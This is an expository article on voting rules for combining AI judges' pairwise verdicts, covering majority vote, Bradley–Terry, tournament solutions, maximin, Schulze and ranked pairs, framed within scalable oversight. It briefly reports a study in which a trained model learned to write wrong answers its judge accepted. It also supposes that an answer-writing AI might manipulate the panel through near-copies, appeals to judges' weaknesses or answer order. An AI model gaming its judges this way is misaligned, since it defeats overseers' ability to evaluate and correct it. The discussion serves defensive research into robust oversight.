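# Fast Condorcet-consistent rules versus Kemeny for combining AI judges' verdicts

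## Turning several AI judges' verdicts into one choice

An AI judge is a language model that compares two answers to the same question and gives a verdict on which is better. Developers use AI judges to test and train other AI systems. They often use a panel of several judges, because a single model may have biases that the others do not share. A panel produces many verdicts, so the developer needs a rule for combining them into one choice.

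With two answers, the rule is easy to find. With three or more, majority preferences can contradict each other, because most judges may prefer a to b, most b to c, and most c to a. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for human voters in 1785, and voting theorists have since proposed many rules for choosing a winner despite it. A computer can apply some of these rules quickly, however many answers there are. Other rules define the winner using the best outcome by some natural measure, and no known method computes them quickly in every case. The best known of these is Kemeny's rule, which puts the answers in the order that contradicts the fewest individual verdicts and chooses the first.

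### Why AI systems judge other AI systems

People cannot check all the work of strong AI systems, because there is too much of it and some of it is too hard for them to evaluate. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise such systems anyway. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames the problem as whether an overseer with limited means can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using substantially fewer resources. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one method, debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Each debater is meant to point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed alone.

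Researchers first used weaker models as stand-ins for human judges, as in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). More recently, they have used the judge's verdicts to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one Gemini model on the verdicts of a smaller one. When the judge saw only the answer, the model in training soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, but the judge stayed reliable for much longer if a critic argued against each answer. The team used mathematics problems so that they could measure errors, but the method is intended for tasks with no answer key, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents. On those tasks nobody can check the panel's choice against a known answer, and a fault in the rule that combines the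 verdicts would carry over into the trained model.

Oversight of this kind is still experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Panels of AI judges are much more common in model testing, and standard testing software supports them.

### Two answers need only a majority vote

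In a debate over a yes-or-no question, the judges choose between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and makes a winning or tied option the sole winner if one voter switches towards it. An odd number of judges rules out ties.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose panels of three and seven AI judges for that reason. They compared a plain majority vote with a vote weighted by each judge's stated confidence. In panels of three, the majority vote was right 53.8% of the time and the weighted vote 55.3%, a difference that was not significant. In panels of seven, the figures were 56.3% and 62.1%. These accuracies are low because the experimenters deliberately prompted some judges with false beliefs,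 so that the misled judges held a majority in half of the panels.

May's conditions require all voters to count equally, but a developer who knows that one judge is more reliable than another has a reason to weight their votes differently. The gain from weighting is limited when the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a nine-judge panel was worth only about two independent judges. With two answers, it is always clear what a majority means, so the developer only has to decide who is on the panel and perhaps how much each judge should count.

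### Three or more answers

Often a yes-or-no verdict is not enough. A developer may have a model write four answers, or a hundred, and want the best of them. One approach is to have each judge score every answer and then average the scores, which always ranks the answers, though some may tie. However, judges tend to be steadier when they compare two answers than when they give absolute scores, which *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason pairwise comparison has become so popular. The results of these comparisons may not fit into any order, because A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A.

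Suppose every judge gives a verdict on every pair of answers. The margin of a pair is the number of votes for its winner minus the number for its loser. The majority tournament is the graph with one arrow per pair, pointing from the majority winner to the loser. An answer that beats every other answer by majority is a Condorcet winner. There can be at most one, because two such answers would each have to beat the other. A cycle is a set of majority verdicts that runs in a circle, such as a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a.

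If no pair is tied and there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every answer loses to some other answer, so a path that starts at any answer and always moves to one that beats it never runs out of steps. Since the number of answers is finite, the path must eventually return to an answer it has already visited.

A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Kemeny's rule and many of the fast rules are Condorcet-consistent, so they can disagree about the winner only when there is no Condorcet winner. Any comparison between them has to concentrate on those cases.

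Cycles can arise even when every voter is consistent. In Condorcet's own example, one voter ranks the options a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b, so two-to-one majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. With AI judges, cycles can also come from a single judge who has all three of these preferences, which voting theory usually assumes voters do not. Qian and colleagues also describe a more basic inconsistency, in which a judge's preference changes with the order of the two answers. They correct for this by asking in both orders and averaging the results. A verdict here means the judge's choice after any such correction.

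### An example with five judges and four answers

Five judges compare four answers, a, b, c and d, in pairs, which makes six pairs and thirty verdicts. The table shows which answer each judge prefers in each pair.

| Pair | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Majority verdict | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | a | a | a | b | a beats b, 4–1 | 3 |
| b, c | b | b | b | c | c | b beats c, 3–2 | 1 |
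| c, d | c | c | d | c | c | c beats d, 4–1 | 3 |
| d, a | d | d | d | d | d | d beats a, 5–0 | 5 |
| a, c | a | a | a | c | c | a beats c, 3–2 | 1 |
| b, d | b | b | d | d | b | b beats d, 3–2 | 1 |

There is no Condorcet winner, because a loses to d, b loses to a, c loses to both a and b, and d loses to both b and c. The first four rows form a cycle through all the answers, in which a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. There are also two shorter cycles, one through a, b and d and one through a, c and d.

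Judges 3, 4 and 5 are consistent. Judge 3, for instance, ranks the answers d, a, b, c. Judges 1 and 2 are inconsistent because their own verdicts contain the same cycles as the majority's. Other sets of individual verdicts could give the same totals, but every one of them would include at least two inconsistent judges. This is because all five judges prefer d to a, and three prefer b to d. If those three were consistent, they would also prefer b to a, but only one judge does. The inconsistency doesn't affect rules that need only the totals, but it matters for rules that start from a ranking by each judge, such as Dodgson's, because two of these judges' verdicts don't form a ranking.

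The margins are also uneven. Every judge picked d over a, but three of the six pairs would flip if one judge changed its verdict. A rule that uses only the arrows treats all six results as equally firm.

### How developers combine verdicts today

Most panels in use have an easier task than this one, and simple rules work well enough for them. *Model Grading*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to the grading tools in its Inspect software, describes a strict majority rule. Several models grade an answer independently, and the answer is scored only if more than half of them give the same grade. An earlier version accepted the most common grade even without a majority, and users can still choose that option. Microsoft's *Grader* documents a similar panel tool that uses the mean score by default and offers majority vote as an option.

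The choice between such rules can affect results even for a single answer. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation by AI models, takes the median of three judges' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot skew the result. Using the mean instead would have changed more than half of the panel scores by over 0.05 on the two parts of the scoring scheme that require the most professional judgment. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, for example, the median is 1 and the mean is about 0.67.

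Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, object to majority voting on other grounds, because it fails when the judges share a bias or the minority is right. Their method has the judges discuss the case over several rounds and takes a majority vote if they still disagree at the end. On one benchmark of difficult comparisons, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash judges from 66.1% to 68.1%, but accuracy fell in some other settings. The method may improve the verdicts, but it doesn't settle what to do when majorities form a circle.

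The Bradley–Terry model is a common way to rank many answers from pairwise comparisons. It gives each answer i a strength s_i and assumes that a judge prefers i to j with probability 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i)). Equal strengths give even odds, and a larger gap makes the stronger answer more likely to win. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. Because strengths are numbers, they always put the answers in order, even when the verdicts contain cycles. With several judges, the usual approach is to average their votes or probabilities, which treats the judges as equally reliable. Qian and colleagues add a reliability parameter for each judge and estimate it from the comparisons, without human labels. On their benchmarks, this did consistently better than averaging.

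Bradley–Terry is a statistical model that also acts as a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains the connection. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer equals its actual number of wins. If every pair has been compared the same number of times, a stronger answer always has a higher predicted total, so the model ranks the answers by total wins. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, gives the same order.

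In the example, answer a wins four votes against b, three against c and none against d, for a total of seven. Answer b also wins seven, and c and d win eight each. The fitted model ties c and d for first place, each with a 55% chance of beating either a or b.

Halpern and colleagues also report that many developers reduce each pair to its majority verdict before fitting the model, because they regard the minority votes as noise. The model then ranks answers by the number of pairs they win, which is their Copeland score. In the example, a and b win two pairs each, and c and d win one each. The fitted model now ties a and b for first place, each with a 75% chance of beating c or d. The thirty verdicts and the statistical model are the same as before, but reducing each pair to its majority verdict has swapped the top two answers with the bottom two.

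The shortcut discards the fact that d beat a by five votes to none. However, Qian and colleagues point out that when a judge's stated probabilities are inconsistent, the direction of its preferences may be more trustworthy than their strength. Their point concerns individual judges, but a similar worry applies to a panel whose members share their errors, because a 5–0 result may then be little better evidence than a 3–2 one.

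Another drawback of the version that counts every vote is that it is not Condorcet-consistent. Suppose three judges rank three answers x, y, z and two rank them y, z, x. Then x beats each of the others 3–2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But the model puts y first, because y has seven votes in total (two against x and five against z) and x has six. A developer who thinks an answer that beats all others should win has reason to look for a different rule.

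### Fast and slow computation

Kemeny's rule is an obvious candidate. It picks the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, it takes the size of the majorities into account, and its objective is easy to state. The standard objection is that it is NP-hard to compute.

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Computing the margins takes polynomial time, since doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the work. With five judges, four answers give 30 verdicts to count, and a hundred answers give 24,750. The number of possible orders of the answers grows faster than any fixed power of the number of answers, so trying every order takes more than polynomial time. Four answers have 24 orders, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have more than two billion billion.

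NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether some assignment of values makes a given logical formula true. A formula with a hundred true-or-false variables has about 10^30 assignments to search, but if the answer is yes, one satisfying assignment proves it and is quick to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses this case to show how a person could verify the claim of a much more powerful AI system.

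In the class coNP, by contrast, a "no" answer has a short proof. One example is the question of whether the same formula is false under every assignment. A single assignment that makes it true proves that the answer is "no". Nobody knows a general form of proof that is always short for a "yes".

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which a judge announces a policy for picking the winner given each pair of arguments the two debaters might make, and the debaters then choose their arguments to suit. Calculating how often a given policy will reward the wrong debater takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any policy exists that always rewards the right one is NP-hard. Similarly, under Kemeny's rule, it is easy to count how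 many verdicts a given order contradicts but hard, in general, to find the order that contradicts the fewest.

None of this proves that a fast method for Kemeny's rule is impossible. That would follow only if some problems in NP have no polynomial-time method, which is the P versus NP question. Most researchers believe that such problems exist, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). P versus NP remains open, but on November 23, 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs for a closely related algebraic question, showing that two classes known as VP and VNP differ. Researchers had regarded this result since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

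NP-hardness also describes how the work grows in the worst case, so a particular small panel may still be easy to solve. For the four answers in the example, a computer can try all 24 orders in an instant.

### The question

Can a fast Condorcet-consistent rule replace Kemeny's for combining a panel's verdicts, and what would the developer lose? The fast rule's choice might contradict many more verdicts than necessary, which is a loss by Kemeny's own measure. That may not matter in practice, because the developer wants the best answer, and if the judges make the same mistake, the order that agrees most with them may not put that answer first. Two rules that perform equally well on honest input could also differ in how easily an AI system that writes the answers can steer them. Such a system might submit near-copies of one answer, or word its answers to appeal to a known weakness in some judges.

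## Rules that use only who beat whom: Smith set, uncovered set and Copeland

The simplest Condorcet-consistent rules ignore the vote counts and use only which answer beats which in the majority tournament. Voting theorists call these rules tournament solutions. Each returns a set of answers, because sometimes the pairwise results don't favor one answer over another. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each answer has one win and one loss, so any rule that treats the answers alike must keep all three.

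These rules are fast, but they can return many winning answers, and the developer then needs another way to choose among them. The definitions below assume that no pair of answers is tied.

### Copeland's rule and the Smith set

Copeland's rule picks the answer that beats the most others. A computer goes through the pairs once and adds a point to the winner of each. With n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a hundred answers take 4,950 steps. A Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins and every other answer has fewer, so the rule is Condorcet-consistent. In the example with five judges, a and b tie with two wins each.

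Equivalently, a Copeland winner is an answer that needs the fewest arrows reversed to become the Condorcet winner. An answer with k wins needs n − 1 − k reversals. Here a and b each need one.

A set of answers is dominant if every member beats every answer outside the set. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty dominant set. There is always exactly one Smith set, because one of any two dominant sets always contains the other. If neither did, each would have a member that the other lacked, and those two answers would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

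The Smith set is also the set of answers that can reach every other answer by following arrows. An answer outside the set can't reach a member, because no arrow leads into the set. If a member x couldn't reach some answers, each of those would beat x and everything x can reach, so together they would form a dominant set without x. The Smith set would then have to lie inside that set, which is impossible because x belongs to the Smith set. In graph theory, the Smith set is called the top strongly connected component, meaning a group of answers that can all reach one another and that no answer outside can reach.

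*Tournament Solutions*, a survey chapter by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, describes a quick way to find the Smith set. The method starts with the Copeland winners, which always belong to the set, and adds any answer that beats a current member until no more can be added. It needs to check each pair of answers only a fixed number of times, so the work grows roughly with n². In the example, the method starts with a and b, adds d because d beats a, and then adds c because c beats d. The Smith set therefore contains all four answers and rules none out.

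### Covering and the uncovered set

The uncovered set is more selective. An answer x covers an answer y if x beats y and everything that y beats, which makes it hard to argue for y on the basis of the arrows. The uncovered set contains the answers that no other answer covers.

In the example, c beats only d, and b beats both c and d, so b covers c. No other answer is covered, so the uncovered set is {a, b, d}.

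Equivalently, an answer is uncovered if and only if it can reach every other answer within two steps. If x covers y, then neither y nor anything y beats has an arrow to x, so y can't reach x within two steps. Conversely, if y can't reach x within two steps, then x beats y and everything y beats, so x covers y.

Two more short arguments show how the three rules fit together:

- Every Copeland winner is uncovered. If x covers y, then x has all of y's wins plus the win against y, so y can't have the highest score.
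- Every uncovered answer is in the Smith set. An answer outside the Smith set beats only other answers outside it, and each member of the Smith set beats all of those. So each member covers it.

It follows that the uncovered set is never empty, and that a Condorcet winner, when there is one, is its only member.

With consistent judges, the uncovered set is guaranteed to exclude any answer that every judge ranks below some other answer, but the Smith set is not. Suppose two judges rank the answers a, b, c, d, two rank them b, c, d, a, and one ranks them d, a, b, c. Their majorities produce the same six arrows as the example, with different margins, so the Smith set still contains c even though all five judges put b above it. The uncovered set excludes such answers because if every judge prefers x to y, then any judge who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, so x beats everything that y beats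 and covers it. According to Brandt and colleagues, every tournament solution with this guarantee chooses from within the uncovered set.

The argument depends on each judge being consistent, which AI judges may not be. In the original panel, all five judges preferred d to a, yet a is uncovered and ties for the highest Copeland score. This is because judges 1 and 2 gave inconsistent verdicts, which let a beat b while d lost to b. A developer could first delete any answer that every judge rates below the same other answer. Deleting a from the example would make b the Condorcet winner. But inconsistent judges can all agree on the same cycle, and this step would then delete every answer in it.

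### What the uncovered set costs to compute

A direct search checks, for each pair, whether the loser beats some third answer that beats the winner. For a hundred answers, that means at most 4,950 pairs with 98 third answers each, or about 485,000 checks, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of answers.

Matrix multiplication does the same job. Let M be a table with a row and a column for each answer, and put a 1 wherever the row's answer beats the column's answer and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying M by itself gives the number of two-step paths from each answer to each other answer, a method that *Matrix-vector representation of various solution concepts* (2016) credits to a 1986 paper by Banks. Adding M then gives the number of paths of one or two steps. For the example, the result is:

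| From | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

An answer is uncovered if its row contains no zero. The only zero is in the row for c, which has no path to b in fewer than three steps.

The running time of this method depends on the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power of n at which the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices can grow. The schoolbook method has exponent 3, and by 2024 researchers had brought the best known exponent down to about 2.371. The true value is 9/4. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method that achieves it, and in November it released a proof that no method can do better. Shpilka (2026) explains the method for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. An outside group has since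 rebuilt the computer-checked version of the November proof and run it through two separate checkers (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

So matrix multiplication finds the uncovered set in about n^2.25 steps, and this approach can't be improved much further. A different approach might still be faster, since the lower bound applies to multiplying matrices and not to finding uncovered answers. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the result concerns how the number of operations grows and doesn't change practical computing. It makes no practical difference for a judge panel, because the direct search is already fast enough for a few hundred answers.

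A developer may also have undecided pairs, either because an even panel split equally or because the developer skipped some comparisons to save money. Brandt and colleagues describe one approach, which keeps every answer that the rule would choose under at least one way of filling in the missing arrows. The number of ways doubles with each undecided pair, but polynomial-time methods exist for Copeland's rule, the uncovered set and the Smith set. The uncovered set also has several competing definitions when there are ties, and *Matrix-vector representation of various solution concepts* lists five versions of covering for such panels.

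### Two smaller sets

A weakness of the uncovered set is that a poor answer can keep another answer from being eliminated. If the example gains a fifth answer e that beats b but loses to a, c and d, then b no longer covers c, because c beats e and b doesn't. This returns c to the uncovered set, which grows to {a, b, c, d}. The set excludes e because a covers it.

Running the rule a second time, on only the four surviving answers, would remove c again. However, Brandt and colleagues warn that repeating a rule this way often breaks monotonicity, the property that winning an extra comparison never causes a chosen answer to drop out.

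Another solution is the minimal covering set, the smallest set such that every answer outside it would be covered if compared only with the set's members. In the five-answer example, it is {a, b, d}. When c and e are each compared only with those three, b covers c and a covers e. Bhaskar Dutta proved in 1988 that there is always exactly one smallest set of this kind and that it lies inside the uncovered set. Removing a rejected answer never changes the set, and the rule is monotonic.

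The bipartisan set can be smaller still. It is defined by a game in which two players each name an answer in secret, and the player whose answer beats the other's wins a point from the opponent. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should always name it. Otherwise an opponent can beat any player who always names the same answer, so the best strategy is to choose at random. A tournament has exactly one best set of probabilities for this choice, which voting theory calls a maximal lottery, and the bipartisan set contains the answers whose probability is above zero.

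In the four-answer example, the best strategy is to name a, b and d each a third of the time. An opponent who names c beats d but loses to a and b, so they lose a third of a point per round on average. The bipartisan set is therefore {a, b, d}.

Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can find these probabilities in polynomial time. The bipartisan set can also be used to quickly compute the minimal covering set, which always contains the bipartisan set. Felix Brandt and Felix Fischer's algorithm starts with the bipartisan set and finds each answer outside the current set that would be uncovered if added to it on its own. If there are any, it computes the bipartisan set of just those answers, adds it to the current set and repeats. When there are none left, the current set is the minimal covering set.

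The table compares the rules on the original example and on the version with e.

| Rule | Steps for n answers | Four answers | With e added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith set | about n² | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d, e |
| Uncovered set | about n³ by direct search, n^2.25 by matrix multiplication | a, b, d | a, b, c, d |
| Minimal covering set | polynomial (several linear programs) | a, b, d | a, b, d |
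| Bipartisan set | polynomial (one linear program) | a, b, d | a, b, d |
| Copeland | about n² | a, b | a |

Each of the first four sets contains the one below it. Copeland winners are always uncovered, but in some tournaments none of them is in the minimal covering set. The poor answer e also affects Copeland's rule, since it loses to a and beats b, which breaks the tie in favour of a.

Dickey and Terzoglou (2026), in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, describe how machine learning research on pairwise comparisons first assumed a Condorcet winner, then turned to Copeland winners, and later to a lottery related to the bipartisan set. Some well-known tournament solutions, such as the Banks and Slater sets, are NP-hard to compute.

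### How many answers remain

With four answers, the uncovered set has one member if there is a Condorcet winner and exactly three if there isn't, so it always excludes at least one. With many answers, it may exclude almost none of them.

John Moon and Leo Moser showed in 1962 that if a coin flip decides each arrow in a large tournament, the Smith set almost always contains every answer. Mark Fey proved the same for the uncovered set in 2008, and Alex Scott and Fey extended the result to the minimal covering set in 2012. The bipartisan set is more selective in these tournaments, keeping half the answers on average.

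When there are many answers, the uncovered set usually contains all of them. An answer x fails to reach y within two steps if y beats x, which has probability 1/2, and no third answer provides a path. Each third answer provides one with probability 1/4, so none does with probability (3/4)^(n − 2). There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the probability that any answer is excluded is at most n(n − 1)/2 × (3/4)^(n − 2). This bound is about 14% for 30 answers and 0.1% for 50.

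The effect also appears at smaller sizes. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021), in *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments*, quote the mathematician Stephen Maurer, who was surprised by a student's simulation of pecking orders in 100 random flocks of 16 chickens. Every flock had at least 8 uncovered chickens, and most had 14, 15 or 16.

Some answers are better than others, so a more realistic model than coin flips assumes a true order of the answers and lets each majority verdict contradict it with probability p, independently of the others. Five independent judges who are each wrong on a quarter of pairs would give a p of about 10%. At that rate, there is a Condorcet winner 82% of the time with four answers, 44% of the time with ten, and about once in 30,000 tournaments with a hundred.

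Manurangsi and Suksompong simulated this model 10,000 times for each setting. With a hundred answers and a p of 10%, the uncovered set contained 80% of the answers on average and the Smith set contained essentially all of them. With a p of 2%, the uncovered set contained only about 10% of the answers. Rules that allow paths of up to three or four steps behaved much more like the Smith set than like the uncovered set, so most of the uncovered set's selectivity comes from its two-step limit.

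Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, proved that the problem remains when error rates differ from pair to pair, as long as neither answer in a pair is too certain to win. In a large tournament of n answers, the Smith set almost always contains every answer if the smallest chance of an upset shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The uncovered set does too if this chance stays above about √(2 log n / n), where log is the natural logarithm. For a hundred answers, that is about 30%.

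They also proved a version for panels with a fixed odd number k of judges, who each make independent errors on each pair. As the number of answers n grows, the Smith set comes to contain every answer if each judge's error rate shrinks more slowly than n^(−2/(k+1)), which is n^(−1/3) for five judges. A larger panel can therefore include less accurate judges before this happens. But if the panel size and error rates stay fixed as n grows, both the Smith set and the uncovered set will eventually contain every answer.

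The uncovered set excludes even fewer answers when many are similar in quality. In another model from Saile and Suksompong, the chance of an upset is close to one half for answers next to each other in the true order and falls steadily with the distance between them. When Manurangsi and Suksompong simulated this model, nearly all the answers were uncovered once there were more than 60, even when the best answer was certain to beat the worst. The same may happen when a developer draws a hundred answers from one AI model, because many of them will be about equally good.

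Evidence from human preferences is more encouraging. Seedig (2014), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, cites empirical work in which the Smith set very rarely had more than three members. Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, tested eleven tournament solutions on real preference data and on simulated voters, including voters whose rankings were noisy copies of a shared order and voters who tended to copy one another. Most of the rules excluded far more answers than the coin-flip theorems suggest.

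The difference probably comes from the assumption that errors on different pairs are independent. A voter with a consistent ranking who underrates one option does so in many comparisons at once, which creates fewer cycles than scattered errors would. An AI judge with unstable verdicts resembles the random models, but a panel that always prefers longer answers would produce a consistent order and a Smith set with one member. That order could still be wrong, so a small Smith set is not evidence that the judges are accurate.

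### Choosing one answer from the set

When a rule leaves several answers, the tie-break can matter as much as the rule. In the example, Copeland's rule leaves a and b, and choosing the winner of their direct comparison gives a. Choosing the one whose only defeat was narrower gives b, which lost 4–1, while a lost 5–0. Counting votes among the three members of the uncovered set gives d, which has seven votes to four each for a and b. A random draw from the Smith set would select c a quarter of the time, even though b covers it.

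Another procedure finds one uncovered answer without computing the whole set. It goes through the answers in a fixed order, keeps each one that beats everything kept so far, and chooses the last one kept. This answer beats all the others that were kept, and each rejected answer lost to at least one kept answer, so the chosen answer can reach every other in at most two steps. The procedure takes about n² operations, but its result depends on the order. In the example, the order a, b, c, d selects d, while the reverse order selects b. If the AI system that wrote the answers can influence their order, it may be able to influence the choice, so the order should be random.

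Brandt and colleagues caution that the probabilities behind the bipartisan set don't measure the strength of the answers. Breaking ties by always picking the answer with the highest probability would violate monotonicity. The developer can instead draw an answer at random using those probabilities, and then no fixed answer would beat the drawn one more often than it lost to it.

A final option is to measure how secure each answer's place in the set is. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong studied how far this narrows the choice in *Margin of Victory in Tournaments*. An answer's margin of victory is the smallest number of arrows whose reversal would remove it from the set, and for the uncovered set a computer can find it in polynomial time. In the example, this doesn't separate a, b and d, because reversing a single well-chosen arrow can remove any one of them. Counting changed verdicts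 instead of reversed arrows separates a from the other two, because changing one judge's verdict on one pair can remove b or d, but removing a takes two changed verdicts.

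## Fast rules that use the size of each majority

The rules in the previous section treat a 5–0 result and a 3–2 result alike. If the judges err independently, they discard useful evidence by doing so. Suppose each judge is right about three pairs in four, and nothing else favours either answer. Each vote then triples the odds in favour of the answer it supports, and opposing votes cancel. A 3–2 result gives odds of 3 to 1 that the majority is right, a 4–1 result gives 27 to 1, and a 5–0 result gives 243 to 1. The difference shrinks when judges share their errors. Five judges who always vote alike provide no more evidence than one judge, so their 5–0 result gives odds of only 3 to 1.

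Maximin, Schulze's rule and ranked pairs all use the margins and run in polynomial time, although ranked pairs can become hard to compute when margins are equal. In the example, all three choose c, the only answer that the uncovered set excludes.

### Maximin

Maximin picks the answer whose worst defeat is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so the rule is Condorcet-consistent. A computer can find maximin's pick in one pass through the margins.

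| Answer | Defeats | Worst defeat |
|---|---|---|
| a | by 5 against d | 5 |
| b | by 3 against a | 3 |
| c | by 1 against a, by 1 against b | 1 |
| d | by 3 against c, by 1 against b | 3 |

An answer's worst defeat also shows how many extra supporters it needs to become the Condorcet winner. Adding two judges who prefer c to every other answer would be enough for c. Answers b and d would each need four such judges, and a would need six.

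The uncovered set excludes c because b covers it, but the margins weaken the case for excluding c. Answer c did better than b against both d (a 4–1 win versus 3–2) and a (a 3–2 loss versus 4–1).

Maximin can choose an answer from outside the Smith set. Suppose three judges rank three answers in the order x, y, z, three rank them y, z, x, and three rank them z, x, y. Four of these nine judges rank a fourth answer, w, first, and the other five rank it last. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by 6–3, and all three beat w by 5–4. The Smith set is {x, y, z}, but maximin picks w, which a majority of the judges ranked last, because w's worst defeat has a margin of 1 and the worst defeat of each other answer has a margin of 3.

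If all nine judges reversed their rankings, w would beat every other answer by 5–4, and maximin would pick it again. Schulze (2018) reports in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that the mathematician Donald Saari rejected maximin because it can identify the same option as both best and worst.

### Schulze's rule

Markus Schulze proposed his rule in 1997 as a slight modification of maximin that avoids these faults. It takes indirect wins into account. A path from x to y follows arrows in the majority tournament, and its strength is the smallest margin along it. One answer defeats another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back. The rule picks the answers that no other answer defeats.

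In the example, a beats c directly by 1, and no other path from a to c is stronger. But c beats d by 3 and d beats a by 5, so the path from c to a through d has strength 3, and c defeats a. The table gives the strength of the strongest path for every pair.

| From | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 3 | – | 3 |
| d | 5 | 3 | 1 | – |

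Answer c reaches each of the other answers with strength 3, and they reach c only with strength 1, so c wins. The remaining comparisons give the full order c, d, a, b.

These defeats can't form a cycle. Suppose x defeated y, y defeated z and z defeated x, and the strongest path from x to y were the weakest of the three. The path from y through z to x would then be at least as strong as the path from x to y, so x would not defeat y. The same argument rules out longer cycles, so at least one answer is always undefeated.

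The winner always comes from the Smith set. Every member of the set has a direct arrow to every answer outside it, and no path leads from those answers back into the set, so every member defeats every answer outside it.

A computer finds the strongest paths by starting with the margins and taking each answer in turn as a possible stopover. For every ordered pair of other answers, it checks whether going through the stopover gives a stronger path. This takes 24 checks for four answers and 970,200 for a hundred. Schulze warns that the loop over stopovers must be the outermost one, or a single pass may miss some of the strongest paths.

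*Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (2021) gives a faster method that finds all the winners in nearly n² steps for n answers, and *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024) gives one that finds a single winner in about n² log n steps. Both methods assume the margins have already been computed. Computing them is probably the slower part when there are about as many voters as answers, but not when the panel has only five judges.

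The result is also easy to check by hand. The path from c to a through d has strength 3. Every path from a to c must end with an arrow into c, and those arrows all have a margin of only 1, so c defeats a.

Schulze counts more than 200 organisations that use his rule, including the Debian software project. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree, also uses it. Schulze also cites random simulations in which his rule agreed with maximin almost 99% of the time. In such simulations nobody deliberately constructs a case like the one with w, but an AI system that writes the answers might try to.

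### Ranked pairs

Nicolaus Tideman published ranked pairs in 1987. The rule goes through the majority verdicts from the largest margin to the smallest and locks in each one, unless it would close a cycle with those already locked. The winner is the answer that no locked verdict goes against. For the example:

1. d beats a by 5. The rule locks it in.
2. a beats b by 3 and c beats d by 3. Neither closes a cycle, so the rule locks in both, giving the order c, d, a, b.
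3. b beats c by 1, a beats c by 1 and b beats d by 1. Each contradicts that order and would close a cycle, so the rule skips all three.

Answer c wins, and the locked order is also the Kemeny ranking. Like Schulze's rule, ranked pairs always chooses from the Smith set. No arrow leads from an outsider to a member of the set, so a verdict for a member over an outsider can never close a cycle. The rule therefore locks in every such verdict, and no outsider can win.

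Schulze's rule and ranked pairs agree here because winners under both rules are immune to majority complaints, a property described by Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2025) in *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*. An answer x is immune if, for every z that beats it, x has a path back to z at least as strong as that defeat. If a judge objects that most of the panel prefers z to x, the reply is that majorities at least as large lead from x to z. In the example only c is immune, so both rules choose it. Answer a, for instance, lost to d by 5, but its strongest path back to d has strength 1.

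### Ties in ranked pairs

The order of verdicts with equal margins made no difference above, but it sometimes does. Suppose one of the four judges who preferred c to d switches to d, so that c beats d by only 1. After locking in d over a and a over b, the rule has four verdicts with a margin of 1 to consider. It always skips b over d. If c over d comes before both a over c and b over c, c wins; otherwise, d wins.

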